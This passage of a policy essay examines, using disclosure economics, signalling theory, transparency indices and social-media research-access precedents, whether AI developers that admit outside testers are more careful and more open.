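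The same reasoning works with several sellers. If three medical chatbots miss 5%, 20% and 50% of emergencies and none of the developers publishes its rate, hospitals will assume the average, 25%, for each. The developer at 5% then gains by publishing. Hospitals will now assume 35% for the other two, so the developer at 20% publishes as well, and everyone can work out the last one's rate from its silence. Economists call this process *unraveling*.

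Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached essentially the same result, in which the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and the seller responds by disclosing everything. Unlike Spence's signals, the disclosure doesn't need to cost bad sellers more. But it must be free and checkable, and the buyer must be able to tell when the seller is withholding something. Grossman contrasts a box labelled with a number of oranges, which anyone can count, with a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's claim to have released its "safest model yet" is like the doctor's, while a claim that the model sends 95% of emergencies to hospital is like the label on the box, provided that outsiders can run the test.

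Outsiders often can't verify a developer's claims. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 discloses a lot over hundreds of pages, but Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not independently reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, some of which depended on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks.

Long documents raise another difficulty, which Milgrom also modelled. If a seller has *N* facts but the buyer can take in only *k* of them, the seller shows the *k* best, and a sensible buyer assumes that every missing fact is no better than the worst one shown. Anyone who reads only the headline results of a system card should assume the same about results the developer left out.

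### Why the result fails for AI testing

In real markets, sellers often withhold information about quality and still do well. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind unraveling, and violating any one of them can prevent it.

| Assumption | How well it fits AI testing |
|---|---|
| Quality has one clear dimension | Badly. ChatGPT Health did well on moderate cases and poorly on emergencies |
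| Sellers know their own product's quality | Partly. Developers can miss flaws that outsiders later find |
| Disclosure costs nothing | Badly. Testing takes staff time and can leak secrets |
| Sellers don't react to one another's moves | Badly. A few large rivals watch each other closely |
| Buyers will pay for any gain in quality | Doubtful. Some customers would rather have a cheaper model, or one that refuses less |
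| Buyers all want the same thing | Badly. A hospital and a software company have different worries |
| Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence | Badly for the public, better for regulators and large customers |
| Everyone knows the range of quality on offer | Badly. Nobody has measured most failures across all the major models |

The assumption about buyers probably matters most. Dranove and Jin report that most patients don't know that hospital report cards exist, and that patients may stubbornly believe their own hospital is above average. Most ChatGPT users presumably know even less about who has tested the model. A hospital system choosing a triage tool, however, can ask for the test results and treat a refusal as bad news.

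Competition can also discourage good companies from disclosing information. In one of the economic models that Dranove and Jin review, two competitors both stay silent, although disclosure is free, because precise comparisons by customers would force their prices down. In another, a seller with good results today fears that customers will expect the same disclosure next year, when the results may be worse. AI developers have reason to share this fear, since an evaluator they allow to test one model will expect to test the next.

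Tests can also be inconclusive, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* analyses a seller whose tests occasionally produce no clear result. He tells buyers when he knows that his product is good, but says nothing when he knows that it is bad. Buyers can't tell whether a silent seller is hiding a bad result or has no clear one, so they think better of the bad product than they should.

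### How researchers have applied this to AI

When *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) appeared, many developers had published ethics principles that outsiders could not check. The paper, whose lead author then worked at OpenAI, urged developers to make *verifiable claims* instead, meaning falsifiable statements whose truth people can assess using evidence and arguments. It compared AI with aviation, where passengers trust an aircraft maker mainly because of the technology, norms, laws and institutions that keep flying safe, rather than the maker's publicity about safety.

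"Toward Trustworthy AI Development", a 2020 paper by Brundage and colleagues, makes ten recommendations, including research into how to organise and fund third-party audits, bounties for people who find bias and safety flaws, and sharing information about AI incidents. It also asks governments to spend much more on computing power for academics, so that they can verify the industry's claims. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some important claims can't be verified.

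The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, applied signalling theory to AI more directly. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023) is about *costly signals*, which are statements or actions that cost the sender something if it backs down. CSET describes four kinds, and each has a counterpart in outside testing:

- *Tying hands* means making a public commitment that is embarrassing to break. Sam Altman did this when he promised evaluators "employee-like access", and his critics have since held him to those words.
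- *Sunk costs* are built in from the start. A company that builds a secure facility for visiting testers has spent the money whether or not anyone comes.
- *Installment costs* fall due over time, as they would for a company that keeps evaluators on its premises for years.
- *Reducible costs* come up front, but the company can recover them later. For example, a developer that spends money on making its models easier to interpret may also end up with a better product.

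The study examines OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI published a detailed system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, and researchers who wanted to understand the model's risks received it well. But the card worked less well as a broader sign of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the company had released ChatGPT four months earlier and set off a rush among its competitors. Google, for instance, created a "green lane" to speed products through its internal reviews. Anthropic, by contrast, delayed its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similarly capable. CSET counted the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost, which made the company's safety commitments more credible.

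Helen Toner, who co-wrote the study, was on OpenAI's board at the time, so she was criticising a company she helped to govern. The study's favourable view of Anthropic has held up less well than its criticism of OpenAI. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises an argument that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models, and later released models that the company itself described as at the frontier. This comes from a critic, and people can reasonably disagree about what Anthropic promised. But a company can stop incurring an installment cost whenever it likes, so the delay in releasing Claude was good evidence of Anthropic's priorities at the time and much weaker evidence of what it would do three years later.

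A similar question came up in August 2026, when OpenAI paused over safety concerns. Toner called the pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios doubted that it would last and noted that several of the company's leading safety staff had recently left. A pause is a stronger signal of commitment to safety than a promise because it loses the company money and customers, but the departures suggest weaker commitment.

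### A worked example

Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that careful developers admit outside testers 80% of the time and careless ones 20% of the time. Out of 100 careful and 100 careless developers, 80 careful and 20 careless ones will admit testers. If a developer admits them, the probability that it is careful is

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

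or 80%. If it refuses, the probability is 20%, because 20 careful and 80 careless developers refuse.

Now suppose developers can control what testers publish. Careless developers then risk less by admitting testers, and 70% of them do. Admission raises the probability that a developer is careful from 50% to only 80/150, or about 53%. Refusal lowers it to 20/50, or 40%. When admission carries little risk, the observer doesn't learn much from either decision.

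The percentages are invented, and the gap between the two groups matters more than the exact figures. Here are both cases, with two more in which something unrelated to care affects the decision.

| Case | Careful developers that admit testers | Careless developers that admit testers | Probability of careful after admission | Probability of careful after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers can publish freely | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
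| Developers control publication | 80% | 70% | 53% | 40% |
| Testers can publish freely, but a security problem stops half of the admissions in each group | 40% | 10% | 80% | 40% |
| Testers can publish freely, and good publicity persuades half of the refusers in each group to admit testers | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |

When developers have innocent reasons to refuse testers, a refusal counts less against a developer, but admitting testers still counts as much in its favor. Self-interested reasons to admit testers weaken that favorable evidence but don't make a refusal less damning. To interpret a developer's decision, an observer therefore needs to know which reasons were common at the time.

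### Reasons to refuse and reasons to agree

Developers have several innocent reasons to refuse:

Security is a concern because more testers mean more chances of theft or misuse. CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, reports that Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 while restricting the model to selected partners. The company's documents made it look open, even though a university researcher who asked for an account would have found it closed.

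*Trade secrets.* In their 2026 paper on auditing, Brundage and colleagues accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential, and that some take an expert to interpret. This supports limiting access to a few qualified people under strict rules rather than refusing it altogether.

Outside testing takes staff time, because someone has to answer testers' questions, find the records and check the report for secrets. A company with a hundred requests from universities would have to turn most of them down even if it welcomed them all. An academic can therefore conclude very little from a refusal, particularly if the company has admitted specialist evaluators.

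If a government order restricts access to models from careful and careless developers alike, an observer learns nothing about either from their compliance. In June 2026 OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly at the US government's request (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). The export-control order that took Anthropic's models offline that month applied even to the company's foreign employees, as Simula notes.

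Developers also have ordinary, self-interested reasons to admit testers. An announcement about outside evaluators gets good press. Testers do useful work cheaply, as METR and Redwood did when they found flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring. And a company that already admits some testers has an argument against laws that would make access compulsory. The White House accord, which has no penalties, came about two months after the FRONTIER Act reached the House of Representatives. Nobody outside the companies knows how much the bill influenced them.

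These motives aren't discreditable, and a careful company can have all of them. They matter because a careless company can have them too.

### Terms, and conduct after bad news

Admitting testers is by itself the weakest of the available signals. The terms of access are more informative, because each important term changes how much a careless company has to fear from testing. Testers given a week with a chat window will miss flaws they would find in a month with access to the model's raw reasoning. Their right to publish determines whether anyone else learns about the flaws they do find.

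The choice of tester matters even if every tester is honest. Dranove and Jin cite work showing that when sellers can shop around among certifiers and disclose selectively, the published ratings are biased even though each certifier's estimate is unbiased. Suppose three testers score a model's safety, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the company publishes only the highest score, it will be about 8.5 points too high on average.

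Testers who depend on repeat business may also be too lenient. Garages that inspect cars for emissions may pass failing ones because a reputation for easy passes brings in customers, and many American motor vehicle departments check on them anonymously. Academics with ordinary accounts could check on AI evaluators in a similar way. They can't repeat an embedded evaluator's work, but they can see whether the released product behaves as the evaluator's report suggests.

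A developer's conduct after an unwelcome finding is even better evidence, because it can no longer hope that the testers will find nothing, and openness is now certain to harm it. In the example, the observer put the probability that a developer was careful at 53% after it admitted testers while keeping control of publication. Suppose the testers then find something bad, and that careful developers would let the full report appear 60% of the time and careless ones 15% of the time. If the report appears, the odds that the developer is careful rise from 8:7 to 32:7, or 82%. If the developer blocks the report and outsiders learn of this, the probability falls to about 35%, lower than the 40% for a company that refused testers from the start.

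Outsiders often don't learn when a company buries a report, so the known cases will tend to flatter the companies. Milgrom's result requires that the audience can detect withholding. Apollo's right to explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions partly meets this condition. The summary of the review of OpenAI's monitoring does not, because its evaluators could not disclose redactions.

Counting bad findings can also penalize the wrong companies. A developer with ten serious flaws might admit good testers, who publish six of the flaws, while a rival with 30 admits nobody and journalists uncover two. Anyone who compares the counts will think the first company is three times as bad. A fairer comparison would account for how hard people looked, though outsiders seldom know this. If customers and regulators don't adjust for it, careful companies will learn to keep testers out.

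Companies can also respond by choosing what testers examine. Hospital report cards in the US encouraged some providers to avoid the sickest patients, which improved their scores without improving their care. An AI developer could similarly invite tests of cyberattacks, where its safeguards are strong, but not of medical advice.

### When access is compulsory

If the law forces every developer to admit testers, careful and careless developers do so at the same rate, so admission doesn't help distinguish them. The observer in the example stays at 50%. The test results can still be informative. Suppose that inspectors find a serious flaw at 20% of careful developers and 60% of careless ones. A clean result raises the probability that the developer is careful to 67%, and a flaw lowers it to 25%. Either result is better evidence than a decision to admit testers whose reports the company controls.

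Compulsory access also reaches companies that would never volunteer. Dranove and Jin note that restaurants usually did not show customers their hygiene reports until regulators made them. A mandate removes a company's choice of whether outsiders test its models. A good mandate also limits the company's power to hide the result, as with the FRONTIER Act's rule that auditors report to the government and the company at the same time.

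Mandates can create bad incentives, though. A drug company that must disclose everything it learns about side effects may run fewer studies of them. Similarly, an AI developer that must hand over all its internal test results has a reason not to run tests it expects its model to fail. Developers may also work hard on whatever inspectors measure and neglect the rest. Requiring particular tests, as well as disclosure of the results, would reduce the first problem but could make the second worse.

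Companies can still send some signal under a mandate by doing more than the law requires. If the minimum is 20 business days and a company offers 60 and gives up its right to redact, observers can learn something about the company from the difference.

### Transparency and trustworthiness

A developer is *transparent* to the extent that outsiders can find out what it does, and *trustworthy* if it would behave well even when they can't. Brundage and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2020, when they wrote that making verifiable claims is "part of, but not equivalent to" trustworthy AI development. They said other things also matter, such as a company's values and whether people it harms have any recourse.

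A developer can be open but careless. It could publish every test result, give access to anyone who asks, and release a model with known flaws because a competitor was about to release one. Outsiders would benefit from knowing the flaws, but they would be right not to rely on the model. A developer can also be careful but closed, testing a dangerous model thoroughly and fixing what it finds without telling anyone how. Outsiders can't tell this developer from one that is closed and careless, and it can't expect the public to trust its claim to be careful.

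A developer's care also varies by subject. Spence pointed out that a characteristic may be a signal for some jobs but not others, because the cost of acquiring it may be related to one kind of ability and not another. OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo and the others are some evidence that it takes the risk of a misbehaving model seriously, but hardly any evidence of how carefully it checked ChatGPT Health, which they don't cover.

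## Transparency scorecards: do developers that admit testers also disclose more?

If admitting testers signals that a developer is careful, companies that do it should also be more open about other things, such as their training data and their own test results. Two scorecards allow a rough check of this. Researchers at several American universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and the Future of Life Institute runs the AI Safety Index.

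### How the Transparency Index works

A *foundation model* is a large, general-purpose model that people use to build other products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and the effects of that use.

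The team invited 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven did: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The team compiled reports on Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI from public documents, and used an AI agent to search for anything people had missed. Two team members then independently scored every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the scores and settled the other 138 by discussion.

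Each company then had a week to respond to its initial scores, and many contested them by email or in meetings. On average, companies clarified or corrected 18.9 indicators, and their final scores were almost ten points higher than the initial ones. The extra points came from real disclosures, but a company with staff to spare can look more transparent than one that doesn't respond.

### Three editions

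| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Between 2024 and 2025 OpenAI lost 14 points and Meta lost 29. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta fell from first to last and OpenAI from second to second-last. No newer edition seems to have appeared. In October 2026, *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, still presented the 2025 results as current.

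The 17-point drop in the average exaggerates how much companies changed, because the 2025 average includes four companies that the team had not scored before. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the project, lists DeepSeek at 32, Alibaba at 26, and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop.

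The team also rewrote the test, keeping only nine indicators unchanged, altering 36 and adding 55. Some indicators are deliberately harder. In 2024 a company earned a point for clearly describing several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. Mistral and Anthropic wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral lost 37 points and Anthropic five, and nobody can say how much of either loss reflects a real change in openness.

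Some of the decline in disclosure was real, even among the highest-scoring developers. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

### The points for outside access

Nine of the 100 indicators bear directly on whether outsiders can test a model.

| Indicator | What earns the point |
|---|---|
| Researcher credits | Disclosing a procedure for giving outsiders API credits |
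| Specialised access | Disclosing whether anyone gets special access to the model |
| Open weights | Releasing the model's weights |
| Pre-deployment risk evaluation | Naming the outside bodies that tested the model before release |
| External risk evaluation | Naming the parties hired to evaluate the model's risks |
| Reproducibility of risk evaluation | Publishing code and prompts so that others can repeat the company's risk tests |
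| AI bug bounty | Running a public reward scheme that covers the model |
| Responsible disclosure policy | Defining how outsiders can report flaws |
| Safe harbour | Disclosing the company's policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators |

Several members of the team, including Longpre and Kapoor, had written the 2024 safe-harbour proposal, which may explain why developers earn a point for offering a safe harbour.

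A company earns most of these points by describing its access arrangements, whether or not they are generous. The point for specialised access is worded so that a company could earn it by disclosing that it offers none. Access also makes up less than a tenth of the total, so a developer could welcome testers and still score badly because it does not disclose its training data.

The total score depends little on access, as a comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI shows. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic earned all but two of the points OpenAI earned, plus several more. The two it missed were for a data-retention policy and a bug bounty. Anthropic does pay people who break its safeguards, but it missed the bug bounty point because the scheme is private.

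### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent the companies a survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

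The institute's indicator for outside testing before release covers who the testers were, how deep their access was and how long it lasted, who paid them, and whether they could publish. But the experts grade whole areas and decide for themselves how much weight each indicator deserves, so no company has a separate grade for outside testing. Readers have to judge that testing from the evidence the institute publishes.

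By that evidence, five named organisations tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release: Apollo Research, SecureBio, the security company Irregular, and the US and UK government institutes. The longest continuous access was two to three weeks, and the tests ended only after OpenAI's own staff had begun using the model widely. Google named three organisations for Gemini 3.1 Pro and gave them a version without safety filters, but published only its own summary of what they found. Anthropic named only the UK institute for Claude Opus 4.7, and let it read the model's full reasoning. The system card for xAI's Grok 4.1 specifies no outside testing, and Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned none. The institute found no public mention of outside testing at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral.

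Meta named the most testers, listing eight companies and research groups for its Muse Spark model. One was Scale AI, in which Meta had bought a large stake the year before, so it hardly counts as an outsider. Meta also didn't say whether the testers had other financial ties to it or could publish their findings.

A separate indicator covers whether independent experts checked the company's own safety tests, for example by examining its data and logs. The institute found no public sign of such checks at any of the nine companies, although testers had been able to try the models.

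Most academics will never be invited to test models, so bug bounties are a more realistic route to access for them. Google's scheme is open to nearly anyone, pays up to $20,000 and lets researchers decide when to publish, though it expects notice. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 but requires a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's scheme for biological risks in GPT-5.5 ran for two months and placed every prompt, answer and finding under such an agreement, which makes it nearly useless to researchers who need to publish. xAI's scheme excludes the behaviour of its models.

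In its summary, the institute praises Meta for bounties that cover catastrophic risks, but its evidence sheet describes a scheme limited to privacy and security flaws. This inconsistency may not have affected the marks, because the experts graded from the evidence sheets, but it is a reason not to rely on small differences between marks.

### Do access and disclosure go together?

The fairest comparison uses evidence from the same period. The Future of Life Institute published an earlier edition of its index in December 2025, the same month as the Transparency Index, and seven developers appear in both.

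| Developer | Outside testing before release, late 2025 | Transparency Index score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | 46 |
| Google | Unnamed organisations, three to five weeks | 41 |
| OpenAI | Nine named bodies, two to three weeks | 35 |
| DeepSeek | None mentioned | 32 |
| Meta | None mentioned | 31 |
| Alibaba | None mentioned | 26 |
| xAI | Unnamed organisations, more than five weeks | 14 |

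The four developers that reported outside testing averaged 34 points and the other three about 30. If the seven scores were assigned to the companies at random, the gap would be at least this large about 31% of the time, so it's no evidence of a link.

However, the answer depends heavily on whether xAI is counted. xAI claimed to have given testers the longest access of any developer, but only in a survey answer that named no testers, so a reader could reasonably exclude it. A stricter reader would also exclude Google, which didn't name its testers either.

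| What counts as outside testing | Average score with testing | Average score without | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's word | 34.0 | 29.7 | 31% |
| The company's word, except xAI's | 40.7 | 25.8 | 3% |
| Only testing by named bodies | 40.5 | 28.8 | 10% |

Whether the data show no visible link or a fairly strong one therefore depends on one doubtful survey answer. No statistical method can fix that with a sample of seven, and choosing the rule after seeing the scores would make the 3% meaningless. The two projects also looked at slightly different models in some cases. For example, the Transparency Index covers OpenAI's o3, while the safety index covers GPT-5.

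The 2026 grades look much more convincing at first. The safety index's Information Sharing area includes whether a company publishes its standing instructions to the model, how it reports incidents and what it tells governments.

| Developer | Outside testing before release, mid-2026 | Information Sharing grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One named body | B+ |
| OpenAI | Five named bodies | B− |
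| Google DeepMind | Three named bodies | B− |
| Meta | Eight named bodies | D+ |
| xAI | None specified | D |
| Z.ai | None | D |
| Alibaba | None mentioned | D |
| DeepSeek | None mentioned | D− |
| Mistral | None mentioned | D− |

Each of the four developers with outside testers has a better grade than any of the five without. If grades were unrelated to testing, the chance of this split would be one in 126. But the same institute gathered the evidence for both columns, and some of the same experts may have graded both areas. Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators also give companies credit for cooperating with the institute itself, by answering its survey and by endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that it organised.

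A deeper problem with both comparisons is that outsiders mostly rely on developers to say whether they admitted testers. A company that let in a good university group without announcing it would appear in these tables as having admitted nobody. Some link between access and disclosure is therefore built into the data.

The four companies with testers in 2026 are also large American developers that can afford compliance staff, sell to big corporate customers and answer to regulators on two continents. Those conditions could lead to both outside testing and long system cards, however careful a company is. Nationality isn't the explanation, since xAI is American too, but nine companies are far too few to separate the effects of size, customers and regulation from those of care.

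Among the four developers, those that named more testers tended to get worse grades, with Anthropic at one end and Meta at the other. Four companies are too few to establish that pattern either.

Companies that change their behaviour might be more informative, because their size and nationality stay the same. Between the two editions of the safety index, Meta went from no mention of outside testing to eight named testers and rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI stopped answering the survey, gave no sign of outside testing and fell from fourth to seventh. Both cases fit the idea that companies that allow outside testing are also more open in other ways, although outside testing counts towards the overall grade, which explains part of the change in rank.

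### Developers that break the pattern

OpenAI is the clearest case of a company that admits testers but withholds other information. Nine organizations tested GPT-5, including Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. Yet OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for disclosing what goes into their models. API access does not help a tester find out whether a model scored well on a medical exam because it had trained on the questions. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

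Open-weight developers break the pattern in a different way. Anyone can test their models after release, and for some purposes that is better access than any invited evaluator gets to GPT-5.5. On the Transparency Index, the five companies whose flagship models were open averaged 50 points, and the eight others averaged about 35. But IBM scored 95, and the other four open developers averaged 39. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are much more widely used than IBM's, averaged only 30, below the closed developers' average.

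DeepSeek's lack of invited testers is weaker evidence of secrecy than xAI's, because DeepSeek can't stop a university from examining the model it has released. A regulator who relied only on the safety index's indicator would miss this difference, since the indicator covers only testing before release. But testing after release comes too late to stop a developer from publishing dangerous weights, which nobody can recall.

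IBM's case also shows that motive matters. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which can ask for documentation before they sign a contract. The safety index includes none of the three, so the most forthcoming developers are missing from every comparison here. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI and Google, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a conspicuously bad score but gain little from a very good one.

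### What developers report and what outsiders find

Companies and outside researchers also tend to study different things. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel and colleagues (2025) compared how 186 reports that developers published when they released models and 183 later evaluations covered effects such as bias, privacy, environmental costs and the treatment of workers. They also interviewed people at the developers.

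Developers reported little on these subjects, often superficially, and they reported less over time on bias and environmental impact. Academics, nonprofits and other outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more widely and more rigorously. But only developers know where their data came from, what training cost and who moderated the content. The interviews indicated that companies gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped sell a product or a law required them.

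Better access for testers does not replace disclosure by the developer. Mount Sinai's researchers needed only an account to find missed emergencies, but they could not have learned what medical text the model was trained on, even with more accounts. Access and disclosure provide different information, so a company that offers one has no obvious reason to offer the other.

### Audit labels and public trust

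A company might still admit testers because it expects the public to trust it more. The closest experimental evidence comes from *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), in which Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-representative sample of 302 about a label showing that an AI system had passed an audit. The label increased trust and willingness to use the system, particularly when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought a label could ease worries about privacy more readily than worries about how well the system worked.

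Survey participants judged hypothetical uses of AI, and real chatbot users may never notice a label. The study also did not test whether trust in a system extends to the company behind it. But if the effect holds in practice, a label would benefit careless developers as well as careful ones, unless auditors are strict enough to deny it to the careless ones.

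## Records from other industries: social media and drug trials

AI companies have let outsiders test their models for only a few years, which is too short a time to show how well these arrangements last. Social media companies began sharing data with academics earlier, and drug companies have paid for academic research for decades. In both industries the company controls what researchers want to study, and critics have had time to assess the value of the research.

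### Data that social media companies took back

In 2018 Gary King of Harvard and Nate Persily of Stanford founded Social Science One, which arranged for academics to study Facebook's data without letting the company approve their findings. Facebook's main release, in 2020, covered about 38 million web links and estimated how many people had seen, clicked and shared each one. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that the figures didn't match a report Facebook had published on its most widely viewed posts. Facebook had left about half of its American users out of the release, those whose political leanings it couldn't estimate. It apologised and blamed a technical error. Researchers kept the data but could no longer trust their conclusions from it about the US. Nothing public suggests that Facebook made the mistake on purpose, but Giglietto could catch it only because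 the company had released a second set of figures.

Facebook also published a library of political advertisements, which included little information about how advertisers had targeted them. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University ran a project called the Ad Observatory to collect that information. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the ads Facebook showed them and its explanation of why they were seeing each one. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, which also ended their access to the ad library's data service and to CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts. Facebook said it was following a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission and that the extension collected information about people who hadn't agreed to it. Two days later an official at the commission told Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not bar exceptions for good-faith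 research in the public interest.

Twitter used to let approved academics collect up to 10 million tweets a month for free. Boutopoulou (2026) reports in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that the company, now called X, withdrew free research access in 2023. Elon Musk, who had bought the company a few months earlier, said scammers and people trying to manipulate opinion were abusing the free service. That is a reason to charge anonymous users, but it hardly applies to academics the company had already vetted.

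Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, less than three months before a US presidential election. It said a newer tool, the Meta Content Library, gave a more complete picture. Academics and nonprofit researchers can apply to use the Library, but most commercial newsrooms, which had relied on CrowdTangle, can't.

### Meta's study of the 2020 election

Meta gave outsiders far more access in a joint study of how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 US election. King and Persily recommended professors Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University to lead the academic side, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*. Stroud and Tucker chose 15 colleagues. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. They and Meta's own researchers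 designed the studies together and registered their plans in advance, and participants consented to the use of their individual data. Nick Clegg (2023), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that Meta had no authority to restrict the findings.

The first four papers appeared in July 2023, three in *Science* and one in *Nature*. They used data from September to December 2020, according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*. One experiment removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Another showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources. A third, by Guess and colleagues, replaced Meta's algorithmic feed with one that showed the newest posts first. The fourth paper measured how much the political news that liberals saw differed from what conservatives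 saw.

People with the newest-first feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes and their hostility towards the other party did not change significantly over three months, according to the abstract reproduced by the Social Science Research Council. A later paper from the same project, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, found that removing political ads for six weeks had no detectable effects on knowledge, polarization or turnout.

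The project also had an official observer, Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. He sat in on about 350 online meetings, interviewed 41 people and read drafts and emails. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but thought other companies should not copy the arrangement, because the academics had "independence by permission". He discussed his reasons with Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

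The academics made the final decisions on design, interpretation and wording, but Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. Meta let them remove features of the platforms but not invent new ones that might reduce polarization. They never held the raw data on individual users. Meta's researchers ran the analyses, and the academics checked the code, sometimes over a shared screen.

The academics also had to know what to ask for. One team wanted data on who followed whom, which Meta wouldn't provide for individuals. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used a different kind of network data, as another team on the project was doing. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

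Meta also influenced the order of publication. Its researchers expected the feed experiments to show the smallest effects and recommended finishing those papers first. The experiments were also the quickest to analyse, so the recommendation may have been simply practical. But the first headlines were about Facebook's limited influence, while a larger paper describing the platform's whole information system was left until later.

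Meta's publicity caused a separate dispute. The company wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out, but held it back after Stroud and Tucker objected. Clegg wrote that little evidence showed that Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarization. Wagner replied that no serious researcher had said they did. *Science* also objected to Clegg's reading, and Wagner agreed with the journal.

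### The emergency changes to the feed

In a September 2024 letter to *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the ordinary feed around the election, partly to reduce false claims of voter fraud. The newest-first experiment used that feed for comparison, but its paper did not report the changes. Readers could therefore have credited Facebook's usual algorithm with protection against misinformation that came from temporary measures.

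Guess and colleagues found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the newest-first feed. Bagchi and colleagues used a different dataset, which Facebook had released through Social Science One, and estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after election day.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. For every 100 untrustworthy items in the newest-first feed, an algorithmic feed of the same length contained about 59. If the emergency changes had cut the number by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown 59/0.76, or about 78. The changes probably affected only the 51 of its 91 days that fell on or after election day, which gives about 68. On these assumptions, the ordinary algorithm would still have shown fewer untrustworthy items than the newest-first feed,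 but by 22% to 32% instead of 41%. The two groups defined untrustworthy content differently, so even this range is uncertain.

*We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) reports that Guess and colleagues stood by their results and said they had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. They had also written in their paper that a different ranking system might give different results. This fairly defends the experiment as a measurement of what Facebook did that autumn, but it doesn't support conclusions about the algorithm in normal times. *Science* published an editorial with the letter because its editors wanted a more prominent caveat, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

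Most details of the 63 changes remain secret. A leaked memo, which Dean Jackson helped write for the congressional committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol, describes 12 of them. Meta reversed several of the changes in late November or early December, so the comparison feed may have changed more than once during the experiment. The academics had committed to a plan in advance, but Meta had no duty to keep its product the same or to publish a log of changes. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a platform could conceivably improve its behaviour while it knows it is being studied. They don't accuse Meta of doing so, and the election gave the company an obvious reason to make the changes anyway.

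### A legal right to data in Europe

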